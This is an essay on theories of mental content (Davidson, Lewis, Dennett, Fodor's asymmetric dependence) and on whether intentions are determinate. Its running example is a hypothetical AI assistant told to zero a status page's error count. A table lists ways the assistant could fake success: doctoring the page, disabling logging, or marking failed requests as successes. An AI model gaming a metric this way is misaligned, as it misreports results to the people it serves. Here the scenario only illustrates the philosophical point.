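# Causal and teleosemantic theories of content and whether they make a person's intentions determinate

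## What it means for an intention to have a definite content

Theories of mental content try to explain how thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions come to be about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) opens with the example of a person who thinks that blossoms are forming. A theory of content has to explain why her thought is about that and not about the sun shining or pigs flying. It also has to explain what makes a person's intention an intention to do one thing and not something close to it.

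Philosophers disagree about what gives an intention its content. Interpretationists hold that a person's mental states have whatever contents the best overall interpretation of her assigns them, and they accept that several interpretations may be equally good. Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and their successors look instead to causes, learning or natural selection, which would fix a content whether or not anyone interpreted the person. *Mental Content* (Schulte 2023) also covers theories that ground content in the structure of representations or in conscious experience, along with writers who doubt that mental content exists or explains anything.

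Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which beliefs, hopes and hatreds all have. An intention in the everyday sense is one particular state of mind with a special part in producing action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the two words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention in the everyday sense. A woman may intend to paint the kitchen next month, buy a roller with the intention of painting it, and later be painting it intentionally. Questions about content are most pressing for the first two, because what she intends is still in the future and may never happen.

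### Content, satisfaction and direction of fit

Content is what a person believes, hopes, desires or says. The belief that it is raining and the hope that it is raining have the same content but are different attitudes to it. A belief's content gives it a truth condition, the state of affairs that would make it true. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) holds that a belief's truth condition makes it the belief it is. The belief that it is raining is the one that is true or false depending on whether it is raining.

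An intention has a satisfaction condition, which is whatever must come about to fulfil it. It has no truth condition, since intentions are neither true nor false. Specifying an intention's content means specifying its satisfaction condition. Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, describes the philosopher John Searle's view that states of affairs satisfy beliefs and desires, but only actions satisfy intentions. If the wind blows a window open, a man who wanted it open gets what he wanted, but if he intended to open it himself, he has not done what he intended.

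Beliefs and intentions also differ in what should change when they don't match the world, a difference philosophers call direction of fit. In Elizabeth Anscombe's classic example, retold in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down whatever goes in. The two lists may end up identical. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas if the shopper has butter on her list and none in the basket, she goes back for the butter. Beliefs work like the detective's list and intentions like the shopper's. According to a 1984 review of Searle's *Intentionality*, Searle holds that a state's content determines its conditions of satisfaction, and its kind (belief, desire, intention) determines its direction of fit.

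The future tense can make intentions hard to distinguish from predictions. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, observes that a person who believes it will rain tomorrow also expects the world to turn out in a way that fits her belief, so expecting a match cannot be what distinguishes an intention. Anscombe's own test was whether the question "Why?", asked as a request for the person's reasons for acting, applies to what she says she is going to do. If it does, she is expressing an intention and not merely predicting.

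Theorists of content call belief-like states descriptive representations and desire-like or intention-like states directive ones. Discussion of function-based accounts has focused mostly on descriptive representations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A theory that works for beliefs must still explain the content of intentions.

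### The status page

A constructed example will make the question concrete. A manager at an online shop tells an AI assistant to "get the error count on the status page to zero". The status page is an internal web page showing how many errors the shop's servers have recorded in the past hour. It takes the number from a log, to which a server adds a line whenever it fails to answer a customer's request. The manager's intention could have any of these contents:

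1. The page shows zero.
2. No errors are logged.
3. No requests fail.
4. Customers are served.

The four are ordered from what the manager sees on her screen to what makes her request worth making. They ordinarily occur together, so she doesn't need to distinguish them when she speaks. But the assistant could do something that brings about some of them without the others.

| What the assistant does | Page shows zero | No errors logged | No requests fail | Customers served |
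|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the page so that it always displays "0" | yes | no | no | no |
| Switches off error logging | yes | yes | no | no |
| Makes the servers send a blank page, marked as a success, whenever they cannot answer | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Makes customers' browsers retry each failed request until it goes through | no | no | no | yes |
| Repairs the underlying fault | yes | yes | yes | yes |

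The row about retries shows that the four contents are not simply weaker and stronger versions of one demand, since customers can get everything they came for while the log fills up with errors. Most people will say at once that the manager does not intend a doctored page, even though one would satisfy her words, read literally. Choosing between "no requests fail" and "customers are served" is harder, and a theory of content should help there too. The distal-content problem is a similar puzzle about why seeing a dog represents the dog and not a nearer link in the causal chain, such as the light on the retina.

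### Why a theory must leave room for error

Suppose that out of the corner of your eye you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to distinguish the representation in your head, its target on this occasion (the paper), and its content (cat). You have made a mistake because the content does not apply to the target. If such a mismatch were impossible, the representation could not have meant "cat". Many philosophers therefore regard the capacity for misrepresentation, in which a state occurs when its content does not hold, as essential to representation.

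Many things that carry information lack this capacity. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, and Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, but only in a sense of "means" that rules out falsehood. If she doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles", however, keeps its meaning even when she is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses these cases, which go back to Paul Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning, to explain that mental content is like the meaning of the sentence.

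The requirement is hard to meet. Fodor points out that a merely possible event cannot cause anything. So if a belief's truth condition were whatever caused the belief, that condition would always have occurred, and the belief would always be true. The best-known form of this difficulty is the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state caused by both dogs and some foxes means "dog" and not "dog or fox".

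Intentions can fail, as beliefs can be false. A theory on which people intend whatever they end up bringing about would make every intention succeed, just as a crude causal theory makes every belief true. In the status-page case, if the manager intended whatever the assistant eventually did, the assistant could not fail to carry out that intention.

### Borrowed content and naturalistic explanation

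A red octagon at a road junction means "stop" because people follow a convention that gives it that meaning, not because of its color or shape. Under a different convention, the same sign would mean something else or nothing. Its content is derived, meaning that it comes from the minds of the people who set up and follow the convention. Words and pictures seem to get their content in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, a sound is a word only because speakers have given it a meaning.

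The manager's sentence therefore has derived content, and English settles fairly well that it means the number on the page is to be zero. Grice explained what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the effect she intends it to have on her audience through their recognising that intention. But his account leaves open where the intention gets its own content. If that content were derived too, one would have to ask what it was derived from. Causal theorists assume that the derivation ends in thought, and that the contents of thoughts are underived (other writers say "original" or "intrinsic"). Their reasons include that human infants appear to have sophisticated mental representations before they understand any language, and that thinking creatures seem to have evolved before systems of communication did.

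Explaining underived content in terms of meaning would be circular. A naturalistic theory of content explains content without using meaning or purpose. Fodor makes this requirement precise by asking the theorist to complete the statement "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no words such as "means", "refers", "believes" or "intends". Grice's account of speaker's meaning does not meet this requirement, but he was not trying to meet it.

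Fodor demanded a naturalistic theory of content because he thought physicists would never list aboutness among the ultimate properties of things, so that "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, replies that this begs the question, since it is not obvious that a property must be identical with, or depend on, the properties physicists list in order to be real. He thinks a naturalistic theory is useful to people who already accept that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that no two things can differ mentally without differing physically. They are committed to a necessary connection between things as different as an arrangement of molecules and a belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell, and without a theory linking the two, that connection is a mystery. The demand has much less force for anyone else. So the failure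 of every naturalistic theory would not by itself show that intentions lack definite contents, because someone who never accepted the demand could say that content is real and has no further explanation.

### Function without a designer

The ban on appealing to purposes looks awkward for teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on biological or learned function, because functions sound like purposes. The functions of artefacts are purposes. A trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because somebody designed or used it for that, so a theory that based content on this sort of function would be basing it on someone's intentions.

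Biological functions offer a solution. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because it helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and reproduce, which explains why there are hearts now. The thumping is a by-product. Karen Neander's 1991 definition is more precise. An item's function is what items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives) and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the item. A function in this sense is a selected effect, and nobody has to have intended it.

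An item can have a function that it fails to perform. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it a failing heart and not a healthy organ of some other kind. Larry Wright's earlier formula handles such cases badly. It says that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there, and it is hard to see how a stopped heart could meet the second condition. The formula also counts some effects as functions when they are not. Suppose a man grips a pole and an electric current running through him prevents him from letting go. The current results from his grip, and the grip persists because of the current, so the formula makes conducting electricity the function of his grip. Wright conceded the point. Neander and Millikan avoid this problem by specifying that selection is the process that explains why X is there.

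Robert Cummins and other critics of selected-effect functions identify the function of a part with its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. Defenders of selected effects object that this gives no adequate account of malfunction, and some of their opponents answer that biology doesn't need a naturalistic one. Malfunction matters to theorists of content because they hope to use it to explain misrepresentation. If a state has the function of indicating cats but occurs in response to blown paper, it has malfunctioned. This explanation requires the state to have a definite function. According to the summary in PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleological theories is that functions are not determinate enough to give mental states determinate contents.

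### Unknown and indeterminate

An unknown answer is different from an indeterminate one. Nobody knows what Julius Caesar ate, if anything, on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, but the question has an answer, and more research might uncover it. There is no fact about what Hamlet ate on the morning after he met the ghost, because Shakespeare never settled it.

The manager's intention could be determinate or indeterminate. It is determinate if it has one content as a matter of fact, whether or not anyone knows which. She may definitely intend that no requests fail, for example, even if the assistant cannot tell this from what she typed and she is unsure of it herself. Teleosemantic theorists usually think of their subject as chemists think of water, as something people recognise easily without being experts on its underlying nature, so on their view the facts that fix her intention need not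 be facts she could report. Her intention is indeterminate between "no requests fail" and "customers are served" if nothing about her, her history or her surroundings favours one over the other. Even a complete record of her life would not then settle which she intended.

The manager's intention isn't necessarily indeterminate just because she never considered the difference. People intend many things without considering the alternatives, and causal and teleosemantic theorists hold that something other than conscious consideration fixes what they intend. An indeterminate intention is also different from an unspecific one. A man who intends to buy a carton of milk, but has no particular carton in mind, has an intention with a definite satisfaction condition, which buying any carton of milk would meet. Asking the manager may not settle what she intended, since she might make up her mind on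 the spot and express a new intention instead of reporting the old one.

An AI system meant to carry out the intentions of its principal, the person it acts for, has to find out what those intentions are. It can do so only if there is a fact about what the person intends.

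## Interpretationism and the indeterminacy it accepts

Interpretationists hold that the manager's intention depends on the whole pattern of what she says and does in her circumstances. On this view, the interpretation that best accounts for all the relevant facts settles what she intends, even if nobody ever works it out. A colleague who knows her only slightly may therefore interpret her badly.

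### Davidson's radical interpreter

Donald Davidson came to interpretationism by asking what someone would need to know to understand a complete stranger's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without presupposing it. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, or prefers true, and in what circumstances. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, excludes detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, because an interpreter who had it would already have done much of the interpreting.

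This leaves the interpreter in a circle, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. She needs to know what the speaker believes to tell what his sentences mean, and she needs to know what they mean to tell what he believes. Suppose he holds "Asa runs" true whenever Asa is running. The sentence may mean that Asa runs, but it could also mean that Beth runs, if he has the odd habit of believing that Beth is running whenever Asa is.

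Davidson breaks the circle with the principle of charity, under which the interpreter holds belief constant while she studies meaning. She assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, which rules out the Beth reading because it would make him constantly wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls the two halves of this assumption coherence and correspondence. On his view, charity is not optional, because a creature whose attitudes made no sense by any standard of reason would have no attitudes.

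According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson holds that the best interpretation is as objective as anything about the mind can be, even though the interpreter has only her own standards of reason to go by. He argues that it could be called subjective only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like, and we have none. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* draws out the consequence that when several theories make equally good sense of a person's behaviour, it is indeterminate which beliefs that person has.

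### Lewis's physical facts and six constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter far more to work with. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in circumstances that never arise, and must derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter only to make the problem vivid. His question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", where "these facts" are the facts about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings.

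His answer is that the correct attributions are those that best satisfy the commonplaces we all accept about persons. He sorts these into six principles, and two of them do most of the work on the mind:

- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given his life. This allows for mistakes. If Karl's evidence and training would have misled us too, we should ascribe the mistake to him. Lewis suggests that there should be some shared way of learning from evidence, and some shared basic values, that would yield approximately our attitudes from our lives and Karl's from his.
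- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. Of the things he could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, which is the value he places on each possible outcome weighted by how likely he thinks it is.

The other four principles connect Karl's attitudes to his language. Lewis prefers to settle the attitudes before the meanings, treating speech at first as more behaviour to explain. That order suits the manager's case, since the question is what she intends, not what her sentence means in English. But Lewis deals only with belief and desire, and hopes that every other attitude, which would include intention, will turn out to be a pattern of those two.

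Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) changes the thing to be interpreted from Karl alone to Karl's kind. Suppose one calculator of a mass-produced model has a fault, so that the hardware state that normally stores a certain number in register 17 no longer behaves as it should. We still say that the faulty calculator has that number in register 17, because that is the number the state stores in calculators of its model. Likewise, Karl's state may be a desire for fame even if it plays an unusual role in him. Lewis can thus account for malfunction without appealing to natural selection. He writes that the scheme that does best for the kind overall is "ipso facto correct". To desire fame is to be someone to whom the best scheme for your kind assigns that desire.

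### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses alongside Lewis's, centres on prediction. When you take the intentional stance towards something, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to notice, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then you predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. People who know nothing about a chess program's code do this when they expect it to protect its queen.

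For Dennett, we attribute beliefs on the basis of a system's behaviour and circumstances, constrained by rationality. On his account, an attribution is true when it belongs to a strategy that predicts the system's behaviour reliably and over a wide range. He thinks the patterns these predictions rely on are real, and that anyone who refused to use them would miss something. But two sets of attributions might predict a person's behaviour about equally well while making different errors. In that case, Dennett holds, no deeper fact makes one set her real beliefs.

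### Two schemes that never disagree

The best-known argument for indeterminacy concerns the reference of words. Davidson needed reference to explain how a finite speaker can understand indefinitely many sentences. With ten names and ten predicates, a speaker can form a hundred simple sentences. Williams (2012) explains in *Davidson on reference* that she can derive what all hundred mean from twenty pieces of information, one for each word. If she forgot what one name refers to, she would no longer know what ten of the sentences mean. For Davidson, the role of reference is "exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences".

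If so, all assignments of referents that yield the right truth conditions are equally good. Williams gives a general recipe for producing rival assignments, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a language has three names, "Page", "Log" and "Server", and two predicates, "is new" and "is full". Suppose also that the three things named are arranged in a ring, so that the log comes after the page, the server after the log, and the page after the server.

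| Expression | Usual scheme | Twisted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Page" | the page | the log |
| "Log" | the log | the server |
| "Server" | the server | the page |
| "is new" | true of whatever is new | true of whatever comes after something new |
| "is full" | true of whatever is full | true of whatever comes after something full |

Suppose the page and the log are new, the server is old, and only the log is full. On the twisted scheme, "is new" is true of the log and the server, and "is full" is true only of the server.

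| Sentence | Usual scheme | Twisted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Page is new" | the page is new: true | the log comes after something new: true |
| "Log is new" | the log is new: true | the server comes after something new: true |
| "Server is new" | the server is new: false | the page comes after something new: false |
| "Page is full" | the page is full: false | the log comes after something full: false |
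| "Log is full" | the log is full: true | the server comes after something full: true |
| "Server is full" | the server is full: false | the page comes after something full: false |

The agreement doesn't depend on these particular facts. On the twisted scheme, "Log is full" is true if and only if the server comes after something full. The server comes after only the log, so this holds exactly when the log is full. The same reasoning works for every name and predicate, because each thing comes after exactly one other. Since the simple sentences always have the same truth value on both schemes, so do the sentences built from them with "not" and "and". So does "something is full", because there is a full thing exactly when there is a thing that comes after a full one.

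No evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, and when, could favour one reference scheme over the other. Williams (2008), in *The Price of Inscrutability*, sets out the argument with two premises: the facts that fix meaning constrain only whole sentences, and many assignments of reference to the parts give the same results for whole sentences. It follows that what the parts refer to is indeterminate. The second premise can be settled by formal proof, so the dispute is over the first. Davidson accepted the conclusion and held that there is no fact about whether "Asa" refers to Asa.

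This indeterminacy matters less for intentions than it first seems. "Log is full" has the same truth condition on both schemes, so an intention expressed by "let the log be full" has the same satisfaction condition on both. The argument makes the parts of a content indeterminate, but not the whole. Lewis could therefore concede in 1974 that truth conditions for whole sentences don't settle what the parts mean, and still hope that beliefs and desires are determinate. The manager's intention would be indeterminate only if two interpretations that fit her equally well gave it different satisfaction conditions.

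### Which contents fit the manager

The Rationalization principle makes such ties easy to produce. Suppose the manager cares only that no requests fail, and gives that outcome a value of 1. She thinks it has a 0.9 chance of happening if she writes to the assistant and a 0.2 chance if she does nothing. Writing has an expected utility of 0.9 and doing nothing 0.2, so she writes.

Suppose instead that she cares only about customers being served. She has never imagined one outcome happening without the other, so she gives both the same probability, 0.9 if she writes and 0.2 if she doesn't, and she still writes. As long as a person is certain that two outcomes will occur together whatever she does, none of her choices can show which one she wants. If the manager takes it for granted that all four candidates go together, they explain her message equally well.

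Her other behaviour narrows the candidates. Suppose she began checking the status page after customers complained, and last month, when the log stopped recording, she asked for a repair. If she had wanted only that the page show zero, or only that no errors be logged, the broken log would have given her what she wanted. Charity also counts against these two contents, since she has no reason to care about a number that no longer reflects what happens in the shop. That leaves "no requests fail" and "customers are served".

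Lewis includes what a person would do among the facts about her, and this matters here. If the manager would reject the blank pages marked as successes on hearing about them, that counts against "no requests fail". If she would reject the retrying browsers, that counts against "customers are served". If she would reject both, the best interpretation probably assigns her something more demanding than either. But she may have no settled reaction. Perhaps she would accept the retries if an engineer described them as a way of getting orders through, but not if he described them as a way of hiding a fault. Then even the complete physical facts about her leave more than one interpretation equally good.

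Customers being served is what makes the rest worth wanting, so charity gives us a good reason to ascribe that desire to her. This doesn't break the tie over what she intends here, because people often intend a means and would not count their intention as carried out if the end came about some other way.

Lewis considers what to say when the best schemes tie. One option is to credit the person only with the attitudes on which the tied schemes agree. On this option, repairing the fault would fulfil the manager's intention and a doctored page would not, but there is no fact about whether blank pages and retries would. The other option, which he calls more daring, is to credit her with every attitude that any of the tied schemes assigns. The manager then intends both things, and the retries fulfil one of her intentions and defeat the other.

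In 1974 Lewis allowed that a person may fit no interpretation perfectly, so that different compromises are equally good, and suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But if someone proved that two conflicting interpretations both fitted all the constraints perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He presents this as a declaration of faith, labelled "Credo". The manager with no settled reaction looks more like the thief, since neither interpretation accounts for everything she would do.

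### Temperature scales and tie-breakers

Davidson argued that such indeterminacy is harmless. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, or 0 degrees Celsius, and having two scales doesn't mean there is no fact about how cold it is. He made the same point about the strength of preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much a person values three options, so do −17, −2 and 13. The second set comes from multiplying each number in the first by 15 and subtracting 32, which keeps the middle option halfway between the other two. Different interpretations of a person would likewise record the same facts in different ways.

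The comparison suits the twisted reference scheme well, because a rule converts one scheme into the other and the converted sentences never differ in truth value. It doesn't suit the manager's case, because anything at 32 degrees Fahrenheit must also be at 0 degrees Celsius, but requests can fail while customers are served. The two interpretations of her intention agree about everything she has done but disagree about whether that outcome would be a success.

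Lewis later added a constraint. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them are really alike. Being green is more natural than being grue, where a thing is grue if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it assigns more natural properties. "Full" is a more natural property than "comes after something full", so the constraint favours the usual scheme. It applies to desires too, and favours interpreting people as wanting a long life over wanting one with peculiar exceptions for those born on Mondays.

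Williams relies on substantive rationality instead. A person can be perfectly consistent in her beliefs and choices and still care about things she has no reason to care about. On his view, the best interpretation makes her coherent and also makes her respond well to her reasons. Everything the manager has done so far fits the hypothesis that she wants requests to succeed until the end of 2040 and to fail from then on. But nobody has a reason to want that, so it is not the best interpretation of her.

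Naturalness and substantive rationality do little to break the remaining tie. "No requests fail" and "customers are served" both describe ordinary commercial affairs, and it is hard to see why one should be more natural than the other. Both are also sensible things for a manager to aim at. The two constraints are good at ruling out bizarre interpretations, but an assistant deciding whether to make browsers retry is choosing between two reasonable ones.

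In *Value-based interpretationism*, Phillips (2023) tries to defeat the permutation argument without appealing to natural properties, an appeal she finds dubious. She proposes that an interpretation of a language can be better because of its value to the people who speak it. One of her arguments concerns utterances that bring about what they describe. When President Obama says to Hillary Clinton "I hereby appoint you Secretary of State", she becomes Secretary of State (setting aside the Senate's part in it). Phillips argues that this works only if "I" refers to the person performing the act. On a twisted scheme, "I" refers to someone or something else, which almost certainly has no power to appoint anybody. Since appointments and promises do take place, she concludes that the twisted schemes must be wrong.

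Phillips considers the reply that nobody would notice if a twisted scheme were correct, since people would still believe that they had made promises and appointments, and would cooperate just as they do now. She grants this and concludes that the value at stake is not practical usefulness. Under a twisted scheme, speakers would have a great many false beliefs about their own promises, and an interpretation without those false beliefs makes them more responsive to reasons. Her argument needs the premise that the appointments really happen. A defender of twisted schemes could deny this, but would then have to accept a very strange view of social life.

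The proposal may work for language, but it can't help the manager. The detailed version is an account of how sentences get their contents, and it assumes that people's beliefs and desires already have theirs, at least in outline.

Phillips also argues that causal and teleological theories are no better off, because they have unsolved indeterminacy problems of their own, face a version of the permutation problem for individual words, and must explain how we refer to things with which we have no causal contact. Some of their supporters accept the first point. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, finds no consensus on how teleosemantics should assign one content to a simple perceptual state, or even on which content is right. He recommends accepting the indeterminacy as a real feature of such states, much as many philosophers accept that vague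 words have borderline cases. But he argues that it need not extend to human beliefs and desires, because these take part in inference.

### What the realist finds missing

A realist about content wants a fact that decides between the tied interpretations. Nimtz (2005) calls the consequences of referential indeterminacy "rather dire", since there would be no fact about what any name stands for. He argues that even philosophers who think verbal behaviour alone fixes reference can avoid them, because they have to acknowledge more facts about that behaviour than Quine and Davidson took into account. The realist further objects that adding constraints on interpretation only ranks the candidates better, and she doubts that the manager's intention depends on a ranking at all. She thinks an interpretation is good because it matches what the manager intends, and so rejects the interpretationist's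 view that the intention depends on which interpretation is good.

Lewis's interpreter has all the physical facts, including any that a causal theorist could cite about the manager's past. Lewis and the causal theorist disagree about how those facts bear on her intention. For Lewis, her history matters through Charity, along with everything else about her. A causal theorist picks out one relation, perhaps between a state in her brain and the circumstances that produced it, and claims that this relation alone fixes the state's content, however well or badly that content fits the rest of her life.

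Davidson called this strategy the building-block approach. It explains the truth of sentences by the reference of words, and then explains reference by something like causation. According to Williams, Davidson accepted that the approach would work if anyone could carry out the last step, but doubted that anyone could. Williams sympathises with this doubt because it is already hard to find the right causal relation between a name and a medium-sized object, and the approach also needs one for unobservable things, numbers, and words like "every" and "not".

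## Fodor's causal theory and the disjunction problem

Fodor made the best-known attempt to find the causal relation that Davidson doubted anyone could find, and he looked for it in thought instead of speech. He held that people think in an internal code, the language of thought, whose symbols are brain states. Philosophers write the names of these symbols in capitals. Fodor had to explain why the symbol DOG is about dogs without assuming that anyone uses it to mean them.

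Fodor knew of only two naturalistic accounts of representation, resemblance and causation, and he thought the first was certainly wrong. If the symbol DOG resembles a dog, then the dog also resembles the symbol, but the dog doesn't represent the symbol. Resemblance also can't single out one individual among several that look alike. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started the modern discussion, gave the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as it does like Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

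### Why the crude theory leaves no room for error

The simplest causal theory holds that a symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it to occur. Fodor called this the crude causal theory in 1987 (quoted in Uslu 2024, *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*). On this theory, DOG means dog because dogs reliably cause it to occur.

But foxes at dusk also cause DOG. Suppose DOG has occurred in a woman's head a hundred times, 95 times because of a dog and five times because of a fox. We want to say that she made five mistakes. But being a dog accounts for only 95 of the occurrences, while being a dog or a fox accounts for all of them. If a symbol means whatever it correlates with best, DOG means "dog or fox" and all hundred of her thoughts were true. This is the disjunction problem, and it would arise even if she had never met a fox, as long as a fox would have triggered the symbol. According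 to Fodor, Dretske accepted a similar consequence, that if a planet has two indistinguishable liquids and someone learns the concept of water from samples of only one, her concept covers both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of unwanted cause besides look-alikes. LSD or a well-placed electrode might cause DOG when no dog is present, and so might a question such as "What kind of animal is named Fido?" The third kind, which gives rise to the distal-content problem, consists of intermediate links in the causal chain, such as the pattern of light on the retina, that cause DOG whenever the dog does.

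The question about Fido shows that the disjunction problem is not quite the same as the problem of false belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes. Someone who hears the question and thinks of a dog hasn't made a mistake, but a causal theory still has to explain why DOG doesn't mean "dog or question about Fido".

### Stampe's normal conditions

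Stampe proposed that only the causes that operate in normal conditions fix what something represents. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so twelve rings represent twelve years of growth. In a drought year the tree may add no ring, and then the rings misrepresent its age. In the same way, one could say that DOG means whatever causes it in good light, at a reasonable distance, in a brain free of drugs and electrodes. Foxes at dusk and LSD can also cause DOG, but on this account they are not part of its content.

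Questions can still cause DOG under normal conditions, because hearing a question is normal. Retinal patterns also remain among the causes, since they occur even in the best light. We could tighten the conditions until only dogs caused DOG, but then we would have to explain why DOG means "dog" and not "dog in good light at a reasonable distance".

Fodor's example of a coin in his pocket shows how hard it is to separate what a thing represents from the normal background conditions. The coin expands slightly in the heat, and both the air and his body warm it. Its diameter varies with the air temperature if his body temperature is fixed, and with his body temperature if the air temperature is fixed. Calling one of these the thing represented and the other a background condition would be arbitrary. A thermometer's reading also depends on more than one factor, but we can tell which one it represents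 because we know what a thermometer is for.

A further difficulty is that DOG could mean "dog" in normal conditions and still mean "dog or fox" at dusk. Fodor makes this point with Stampe's example of tree rings, imagining an insect that bores ring-like marks into the wood. Even if rings formed normally represent the tree's age, it doesn't follow that the insect's marks misrepresent it. They might represent the insect's activity, or nothing at all.

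In 1984 Fodor thought that only an appeal to function could solve the disjunction problem. He held that symbols in the language of thought get their content from the natural function of the mechanisms that produce them, and he accepted that a belief formed with everything working properly must therefore be true. By 1990 he had abandoned this view, partly because he had come to think that natural selection cannot distinguish between properties that occur together. He had already rejected Dretske's proposal that a learning period fixes a symbol's content, because a fox would also have triggered the symbol if one had appeared during that period.

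Fodor's other reason, according to Boghossian, was that in ordinary thinking a person musing about horses may go on to think about cows. No cow caused the thought, but it is still about cows and nothing has gone wrong. Fodor therefore thought it a mistake to look for special circumstances in which only cows cause COW. Symbols keep the same meaning even though many kinds of thing cause them, a feature he called robustness.

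### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's new idea was to compare a symbol's causes with one another. In "A Theory of Content" (1990) he gave conditions that, for DOG, come to this. DOG means "dog" if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause DOG.
2. Dogs have actually caused some occurrences of DOG.
3. If anything other than a dog causes DOG, its doing so depends on dogs' causing DOG, and dogs' causing DOG does not depend on it in turn.

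The third condition is the important one and gives the theory its name, asymmetric dependence. Fodor meant the conditions to be sufficient for having a content, not necessary. Symbols for "not" or "plus" may get their contents in some other way, since it is hard to see how negation or addition could cause anything.

Foxes cause DOG at dusk only because dogs cause it and foxes then look like dogs. If the woman's brain stopped producing DOG in response to the way dogs look, foxes would stop triggering it too. But she could learn to tell foxes from dogs in any light, and dogs would still trigger it. The foxes' power to cause DOG therefore depends on the dogs' power to cause it, and not the reverse. So on Fodor's theory DOG means "dog", and the woman is mistaken when a fox causes it. For a similar reason, DOG does not mean "dog or fox". Without the law that dogs cause DOG, there would be no law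 that dogs or foxes cause it, whereas dogs could go on causing DOG if foxes stopped.

Questions aren't a problem for Fodor's theory either, because the question about Fido makes people think of a dog only if they already have a symbol that dogs can trigger. A Gifford Lecture applies the same test to the word "cat". Pictures and statues of cats and the sound "meow" all prompt people to say "cat", but on Fodor's view none of them would if cats didn't.

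The dependence must hold at a single time. Pavlov's dogs salivated at food and later at a bell, and the bell probably worked only because the food had worked first. But salivation doesn't mean "food". To exclude such cases, Fodor requires that breaking the fundamental link would immediately break the others, whichever arose first.

How one breaks the link makes a difference.

| What changes | Do dogs still trigger DOG? | Do foxes at dusk still trigger it? |
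|---|---|---|
| Her brain stops producing DOG in response to the way dogs look | no | no |
| She learns to tell foxes from dogs in any light | yes | no |
| Dogs come to look like cats | no | yes |

The first two changes give Fodor the result he wants. The third gives the opposite result, because foxes still look the way dogs used to look, so he needs a reason to ignore that change.

Boghossian offers a way to make the comparison precise. In some possible situations only dogs cause DOG, and in others something else causes it and dogs don't. DOG means "dog" if some situation of the first kind is closer to reality than any of the second. Perhaps changing the look of every dog would be a greater departure from reality than improving one woman's eyesight, in which case the third row is not a problem for the theory. Fodor disliked translating his theory into claims about possible situations and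 preferred to treat laws and the relations between them as basic, though he sometimes used such translations himself.

### Fodor's answer for intermediate links

The retinal pattern is a harder case. Suppose dogs could cause DOG only by producing one particular pattern. The link from dogs to DOG would then depend on the link from the pattern to DOG. The reverse would not hold, since the pattern would trigger DOG however it arose. By Fodor's test, DOG would mean the pattern.

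Fodor replies that no single pattern plays this role. People recognise a cow by sight, smell or sound, and someone with the right background beliefs can recognise one from almost anything. He writes that "the barest whiff or glimpse of cow can do the job". The link between cows and COW therefore depends on an endless disjunction of stimulations ("this pattern or that smell or…"), and Fodor denies that a simple symbol could mean such a disjunction.

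Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge Fodor's reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further difficulty. If dogs can trigger DOG by many routes, there may no longer be any fundamental link. If the sight of a dog stopped triggering DOG, a bark would still do so, and the link between dogs and DOG would survive. If dogs changed so much that they no longer looked or sounded like dogs, the old sights and sounds would still trigger the symbol. There would then be no link on which all the others depend, and the theory would give DOG no content.

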